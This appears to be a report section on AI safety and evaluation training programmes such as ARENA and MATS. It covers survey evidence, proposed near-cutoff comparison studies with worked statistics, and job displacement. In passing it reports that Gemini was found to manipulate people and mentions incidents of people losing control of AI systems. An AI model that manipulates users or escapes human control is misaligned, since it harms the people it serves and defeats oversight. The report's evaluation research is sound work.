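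These limits suggest that training is most valuable for people who already have the experience, clearance or independence that employers need and lack only knowledge of AI evaluation. A financial auditor who learned to recognise weak elicitation would help fill the gap that Latham & Watkins describe, as would a government security specialist who learned to test AI agents. A new graduate with the same technical knowledge would still need supervision and an employer with access.

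### Will AI systems do the junior work?

Employers who spoke to MATS Research expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years (roughly 2027 to 2030). Some teams at frontier developers already used AI agents to build whole features. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools because they noticed when the code was badly designed, whereas juniors often accepted bad code that someone else then had to rewrite.

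When a reader asked how well MATS's earlier report on hiring, from 2024, had held up, MATS staff said they hadn't formally checked. Forecasts about jobs in a field that changes this fast deserve caution. Still, in its 2025 job advertisement, Apollo invited applicants to help automate "the entire evals pipeline", from thinking of tests to generating them, running them and analysing the results. That automation would reduce the amount of work left for later recruits.

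How much automated tools reduce hiring depends on which tasks they can do. Apollo estimates that running tests is only about a tenth of the work, so automating that alone would save little work. METR's failed attempt to automate test design suggests that this task is harder to automate.

Cheaper evaluations may also lead people to run more of them. If tools remove a share a of the labour in each evaluation, the total amount of work stays the same when the number of evaluations rises by a factor of:

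1 / (1 − a)

If AI did 60 per cent of the work, evaluators would have to carry out two and a half times as many evaluations to keep the same number of people busy. That is plausible in a field so short of tests, but someone would have to pay for the extra evaluations. More of the remaining work would be choosing what to measure, checking whether an AI-written test measures it, and deciding what to tell a developer or regulator. Employers now give these tasks to senior staff.

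Junior evaluators have usually learned judgement by doing routine work, such as writing questions and reading hundreds of transcripts, and having someone correct their mistakes. If AI systems do that work, employers save money now but may later have fewer people who can check the systems. Courses could replace some of the lost practice by giving students AI-written evaluations with hidden faults, such as a scorer that rejects correct answers, and asking them to find the faults.

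## What is known about the programmes' effects

Most of the public evidence about these programmes comes from the people who run them. It mainly covers what participants learn and what work they go on to do. There is much less evidence on whether the training improves their evaluations, or whether anyone acts on the results.

### What participants learn

ARENA asked its 26 participants to rate their own skills out of ten before the course and on the last day. Average confidence rose from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluating language models, from 5.0 to 8.1 in designing an evaluation, and from 4.5 to 8.3 in building an AI agent. Participants also estimated how long it would have taken them to learn each week's material equally well on their own.

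| Week | Confidence before | Confidence after | Weeks needed alone | Participants who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks (optional) | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 5 |
| How language models work internally | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 8 |
| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 1 |

The remaining three participants preferred the final week of projects and careers advice.

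Participants' confidence rose most in ARENA's evaluation week, but that week also saved them the least time, about a day and a half by their own estimate. ARENA accepts that they could have learned much of this material independently. The weeks on reinforcement learning and on models' internals seem to have taught things that are harder to learn alone. Some participants felt the evaluation week lacked teaching on baselines and statistical significance, and adding more of it might increase the time saved.

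The estimates assume that people would have studied without the course. One participant said ARENA's main benefit was that it "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". If many of the others would soon have given up studying on their own, the 1.3-week estimate understates how much the course helped them.

Self-ratings are a poor measure of skill. When ARENA asked participants at the end how accurate their first ratings had been, most said they had been about right, but a significant minority said they had rated themselves too low and two said too high. For those who had rated themselves too low, part of the reported gain only corrects the first rating. Self-ratings can also understate gains, because someone who has learned how easily an evaluation goes wrong may give a more modest rating than a beginner would.

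A direct test of the programme's effect would take little effort. ARENA could give participants an evaluation with several hidden faults on the first day and a similar one on the last, and count how many faults they find each time.

No results of this kind seem to be public for the Valencia programme, nor do any figures on its graduates' jobs. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest*, published the month after the final week, reports neither. The best available evidence comes from one student, Mason-Williams, who writes that the course gave him a new way to check whether an evaluation measures what it is supposed to, which he finds particularly useful when reviewing other people's research. The organisers hoped to teach this, but he was already a doctoral student working on AI, and one student's favourable account is not enough for King's or any other university to judge a course by.

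### What they do next

When ARENA 8.0 ended, six of its 26 participants had full-time jobs in AI safety that would start within four months. All six had received their offers before the course began, so the course can't have got them the jobs, though it may have made them better at the work. Another six were still in hiring processes, two of which had come about because the participants were at ARENA. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", but neither had yet led to a job.

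Participants' average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them also rose from 7.4 to 8.7, and 18 of the 26 said their career goals had shifted at least partly. A count of jobs on the last day would not measure these changes, or the benefit to people who discover that the field doesn't suit them, which ARENA considers equally useful.

In 2024, the research programme MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Of those who replied, 49 per cent were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently.

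Those two groups make up about 56 of the roughly 157 people MATS asked. The share was 78 per cent among those who replied, but the true share would be 36 per cent if none of the 85 who didn't reply were doing such work, and 90 per cent if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people whose careers are going well are probably more willing to answer a survey about them.

The survey also addresses the concern that safety training supplies people to capabilities research. Only one respondent (1.4 per cent) reported working on capabilities. Including two more who replied after the analysis would raise the share to 4 per cent, though MATS considers that figure misleading because it leaves out other late replies. Alumni on safety teams at the largest AI developers generally described their work as alignment or control. A critic who thinks those teams mostly help their employers sell products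 would count these alumni as working on capabilities, which would make the share much higher.

When MATS asked alumni how the programme had affected their published research, 78 per cent said the publication would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without it. This figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" is a weak claim. The answers about speed are more informative. Ten per cent of alumni reported that MATS brought publication forward by more than six months, and another 14 per cent reported a gain of one to six months.

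Thirty per cent of alumni also said they would have taken part without any stipend. People this keen may well have entered the field anyway, in which case MATS's good results partly reflect whom it admits. But someone who would give up months of pay to attend presumably expects to gain a lot from it, so the answer doesn't show that the programme made no difference. MATS used feedback like this when it cut the stipend from $40 an hour to $30 before its winter programme of 2023–24.

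In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni again and received 123 replies. An unsigned analysis, part of an effort to improve how MATS selects people, covers 106 of the replies. It says engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and suggests treating the results as an upper bound.

Its employment figures are hard to interpret even on those terms. When the cohorts in the table are added together, about 95 per cent of respondents are at AI safety organisations and about 81 per cent are at frontier AI developers, so at least three-quarters must be counted in both categories. The accompanying text gives a lower range for safety organisations, from 50 to more than 80 per cent. It would be better not to quote these numbers as a placement rate until somebody explains the categories.

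The answers about how MATS helped are clearer. Respondents most often mentioned better research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). According to the analysis, connections and credentials matter more than skill. That is right if the last three are added together, but skill was mentioned more often than any one of them.

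The most striking claim about any programme is that Apollo Research, a specialist evaluation company, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". MATS published this reply to the 2024 survey without a name, and Ryan Kidd of MATS has since attributed it to Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo. Hobbhahn is better placed than anyone to know how the company began, but he can't know whether somebody else would have started a similar one a year later. If he is right, this outcome could matter more than dozens of ordinary placements, because Apollo created new evaluation jobs. However, it is a single success that MATS chose to publicise, and the programme teaches research in general.

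Very few programmes have records of participants' plans before admission. One exception is an introductory course on AI alignment, run from Cambridge in 2022, which offered places to 342 people at a cost of £440 each. Its organisers judged that 18 of them were already working on AI safety when they joined. By the follow-up, 123 were. Of the additional 105, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and the organisers believed that most of them would not be working on AI safety without the course.

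The course cost about £150,000 in total, which is £1,400 for each of the 105 people or £7,500 for each of the 20. The organisers argue that it also helped the other 85 find useful work sooner, so the second figure may be too high. The cost per person varies fivefold depending on whom the course is credited with helping, which the organisers judged from old application forms. About 450 people applied, and following up the hundred or so whom the course turned away would have given much stronger evidence of its effect.

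### A review of 17 programmes

In 2026, Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, looked for public evidence of impact from 17 AI safety talent programmes, including ARENA and MATS. She used AI to search for figures and then checked each one against the programme's own pages.

| What the programme had published | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, including rejected applicants | 0 |
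| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method beside the headline figure | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |

None of the 17 programmes trains only evaluators, and the Valencia programme isn't among them, so the results are about the wider field that includes evaluator courses. They also cover only what programmes publish, and staff may know more.

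Some of the strongest claims were the hardest for readers to check. LASR Labs, a research programme, said in recruitment posts that 90 per cent of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, said that a quarter of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define the term or say how many graduates it had asked. Programmes that published full reports, such as ARENA and MATS, tended to claim less.

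Thomas-Walters noticed that the programmes with the most money seemed to share the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd thought this was a selection effect, because a programme that struggles to raise money has more reason to commission such a report. If he is right about the motive, funders probably haven't been asking the richer programmes for one.

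Kidd's main reply was that MATS aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, even if some of them would have entered the field anyway. The value of this speed depends on how long the work will matter. Bringing someone into the field six months early adds a twentieth to their contribution if their work is useful for ten years, but a sixth if everything important will happen in the next three. A funder who expects dangerous AI soon should therefore value speed more.

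But showing that a programme helps people enter the field sooner also requires a comparison group. As Thomas-Walters pointed out, a researcher could measure how many months admitted and rejected applicants take to find their first job in the field, which may even be easier than judging whether they would ever have found one.

Kidd next argued that MATS could lose the mentors it depends on if it assigned fellows by lottery. Mentors volunteer their time and want to choose the people they work with, and good mentors are scarcer than good fellows. Kidd also thought that only a few years were left to influence advanced AI, so a weaker cohort or a wait of 6 to 18 months for results would be a serious loss.

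These are reasonable objections to a randomised trial at MATS, but they matter little for a follow-up of applicants it has already accepted or rejected, which would take no mentors' time and would not make any cohort weaker. Eighteen months is also not very long for a programme that was preparing its eleventh cohort in 2026, and if MATS had started such a study with its fifth cohort, it would have the answer by now.

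Kidd said that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed, unpublished reviews of MATS's impact. He thought its staff might judge such programmes better than outsiders who didn't know the research, though he would welcome an independent analysis by a capable team. The reviews may well be good, and they are a reason not to assume that the funder's grants are based only on placement figures. But because they are unpublished, applicants choosing between programmes and other donors can't use them, and outsiders can't check them for mistakes.

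The review immediately led ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps, to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good says it reported the survey response rate, tried to allow for people who didn't reply, calculated a full cost per outcome and set out the assessment's limitations. It chose its outcome measures before it surveyed alumni, though not before their courses began. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next cohort.

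### Comparing people on either side of the line

Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants just above a programme's admission cutoff with those just below it, because the two groups should be similar. Economists use this method to study research grants and start-up accelerators, and most programmes have the application scores it needs.

The simplest version compares the two groups directly. If 60 per cent of those just above the line and 40 per cent of those just below it work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, the apparent effect is 20 percentage points.

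Some of that gap may be there because people with higher scores do better anyway. A regression discontinuity design allows for this by estimating how outcomes rise with the score, and then looking for a sudden jump at the cutoff:

outcome = a + b × (score − cutoff) + τ × admitted

Here "admitted" is 1 for people who got in and 0 for those who didn't, b is the change in the outcome that goes with each extra point on the application, and τ is the jump that goes with admission, which is the estimated effect of the programme. If each extra application point goes with a rise of 3 percentage points in the chance of a safety job, and the admitted group scored 4 points higher on average, then 12 of the 20 percentage points would have appeared without any programme, leaving an effect of 8 percentage points.

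Researchers could do much of this with existing records, by matching old application scores to people's current jobs and publications, which are often public. They would need applicants' consent or another legal basis, since people applied for a place and not to join a study. They should also define success in advance and have someone who doesn't know who was admitted code the outcomes. Otherwise they could easily count a consultancy job as AI safety work only when the person had been admitted.

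The number of people is a bigger obstacle. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between shares p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs this many people:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two shares. For 60 and 40 per cent, n is about 97. For 50 and 40 per cent it is about 388, because a difference half as large needs four times as many people. A discontinuity design needs more again, since it has to estimate b as well as τ.

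ARENA has fewer than 30 people in a cohort. With 30 in each group, the margin of error on the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/30 + 0.4 × 0.6/30) ≈ 25 percentage points

An observed difference of 20 points could therefore mean anything from a 5-point loss to a 45-point gain. A study of this size would miss a true 20-point effect about two times in three, and readers might mistake that result for evidence that the programme doesn't work. ARENA would need to combine at least four cohorts, even if it counted every participant and not just those near the line. Thomas-Walters would prefer several programmes to pool their data, which would give a usable answer for the programmes as a group but not for each one.

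MATS is larger, but it has no single cutoff. In 2026 it had about 2,200 applicants. An automated review scored them and reduced the pool to about 600. Mentors then ranked those who had applied to work with them and chose about 120 to receive offers. A researcher could instead compare the last person each mentor accepted with the first on that mentor's waiting list. If this gave 50 usable pairs per cohort, two cohorts would be enough to detect the 20-point difference.

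Comparing accepted with rejected applicants could also understate the programmes' combined effect, because someone who narrowly misses a place at MATS may join one of the many other fellowships now available a few months later. The comparison would then measure how much better MATS is than the alternatives, which is useful to a funder choosing between programmes.

A commenter who has worked with ML4Good objected that a near-miss study compares only applicants close to the admission cutoff. In their experience, a bootcamp runs mainly for its best three participants, who often achieve more than the other twelve combined. When another commenter also asked about exceptional people, Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may do more for those near the cutoff. Nobody has the data to settle which group benefits more.

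Both can be right about different decisions. A study at the cutoff is good evidence on whether a programme should admit 70 people instead of 60, but much weaker evidence on whether the programme should exist, especially if it occasionally produces another organisation like Apollo.

Programmes may not be very good at identifying the best people. In one exercise, a senior researcher revisited early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average rating had barely changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. One of the two strongest performers was first rated "below average". If early ratings are this unreliable, people just above and just below a cutoff are similar, as the method requires.

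A lottery would give even stronger evidence. A programme with 40 clearly qualified applicants for its last 20 places could draw names and follow both groups. If the scores can't separate those 40 people, the programme is already choosing between them more or less by chance, without telling them. This weakens the objection, which some people raise, that a draw is unfair to an applicant who earned a place and lost it.

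### When a graduate takes somebody else's job

Even a perfect comparison of admitted and rejected applicants leaves out the other people who wanted the same jobs. A graduate may get a post at an evaluation company only because of a course, when the company could have hired someone else just as good. In that case the course changes who does the work without increasing how much gets done, which economists call displacement.

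A hypothetical programme costs $1 million, trains 100 people and has the same career results as the earlier example. Employers could have filled 15 of the 20 extra posts with someone equally capable.

| What the funder counts | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates in safety jobs | 60 | $17,000 |
| Graduates who wouldn't otherwise have such a job | 20 | $50,000 |
| Posts that no equal would have filled | 5 | $200,000 |

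A programme that advertises its placement rate is reporting the measure in the first row. Surveys that ask alumni what they would have done without the programme are attempts to estimate the second, and a near-miss study would be another. None of the 17 programmes had published anything on the third.

Displacement can even make a near-miss study overstate a programme's effect on employment. Suppose two equally good applicants to a course want the same job, and the course admits only one of them. The graduate gets the job and the other applicant doesn't. The study finds a difference in employment of 100 percentage points, although one of the two would have been hired even without the course. The overstatement is greatest when applicants to a programme later compete for the same few jobs, as people who want to work in evaluation often do.

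Displacement is probably high for junior research posts, which attract plenty of good applicants, and lower for experienced people who can supervise others. The field still gains someone if the second-choice candidate takes another safety job that would have stayed empty, but not if they go back to their old career. Graduates who start an organisation don't take an existing post, though they may compete with others for grants and senior staff.

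Employers know best what they would have done if a programme's graduate hadn't applied, because they have seen the other candidates. A programme could ask the hiring manager this one question soon after each hire. 80,000 Hours has come close to this in its work as a headhunter, noting that in 15 of its placements the employer hired someone it hadn't otherwise been considering. Records of how long jobs stay vacant and how often employers readvertise them would also help.

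A programme can also be useful to an employer without adding anyone to the field. Reading hundreds of applications takes time, and a candidate who has spent three months working under a trusted researcher is easier to judge than one known only from a good CV. Thomas-Walters agreed that this screening helps employers, and suggested asking them what it would have cost to find the same person. If screening is the main benefit, a programme should measure the staff time it saves employers, and a funder might get the same result more cheaply from a shared test or a database of candidates.

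### From trained evaluators to changed decisions

People in these programmes do evaluation work. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* describes an Oxford mathematics undergraduate who was developing tests with two researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, drawing lessons from recent incidents in which people lost control of AI systems. Because she was working directly with a government tester, her results are more likely than most to reach somebody who can use them.

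Her route also shows how hard it is to credit any one programme. She had already worked on evaluations with Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and was due to join the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Another fellow on the ERA list had previously taken a BlueDot course. If either of them later finds an important flaw in a model, several programmes could reasonably claim to have helped.

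It is harder to tell whether training makes the evaluations better. A list of publications is not enough to judge this. In the 2024 survey, the most common kind of publication by MATS alumni was a post on the online forum LessWrong, and such posts vary widely in quality. A programme could instead take reports by its graduates and by comparable people it had rejected, remove the names, and ask experienced evaluators to look for errors. It could also check two years later whether anyone had reused the tests or found them broken.

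Some evaluations have changed what developers did. Google made Gemini less likely to manipulate people after FAR.AI exposed the problem, and developers fixed faults that British and American government testers had found before release. Crediting training with any of these fixes would require knowing who did the testing, how they learned to do it, and whether their team would have found the fault without them.

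Apollo is the example that comes closest to linking a training programme to decisions about AI models. Hobbhahn took part in MATS and credits it with the company's existence, and Apollo tests models from leading developers. Whether those tests affect decisions is less certain, because Apollo itself had trouble turning its results on o1-preview into firm recommendations. Its work may well have influenced other decisions, since evaluators often give developers their findings in confidence, but outsiders cannot check this.

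The best example concerning present harms is the work of Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji, who tested commercial face-analysis software, after which error rates for darker-skinned women fell. They did this some years before most of today's certificates went on sale, so it shows what skilled outsiders can achieve but not what a certificate adds. BABL AI advertises its auditor training partly with graduates' testimonials, which are weaker evidence than a survey with a known response rate.

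Programmes could look for their own examples by starting with 20 changes that developers or employers made because of an outside test, then asking the people involved who found the problem and what that person had needed to know. If several of the people who found problems had learned this on a course and couldn't easily have learned it elsewhere, that would be better evidence for training than another placement rate. It would also be useful for funders to know if most were experienced engineers who had never taken a course.

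Hiring records could show whether harm to job applicants falls, but no similar records exist for catastrophic risk. Kidd accepts that no one can directly observe a reduction in existential risk in the near term, and warns that the substitute measures people use may be badly misleading. For example, researchers still disagree about whether training models on human feedback, one of the field's best-known techniques, has made AI safer or more dangerous.
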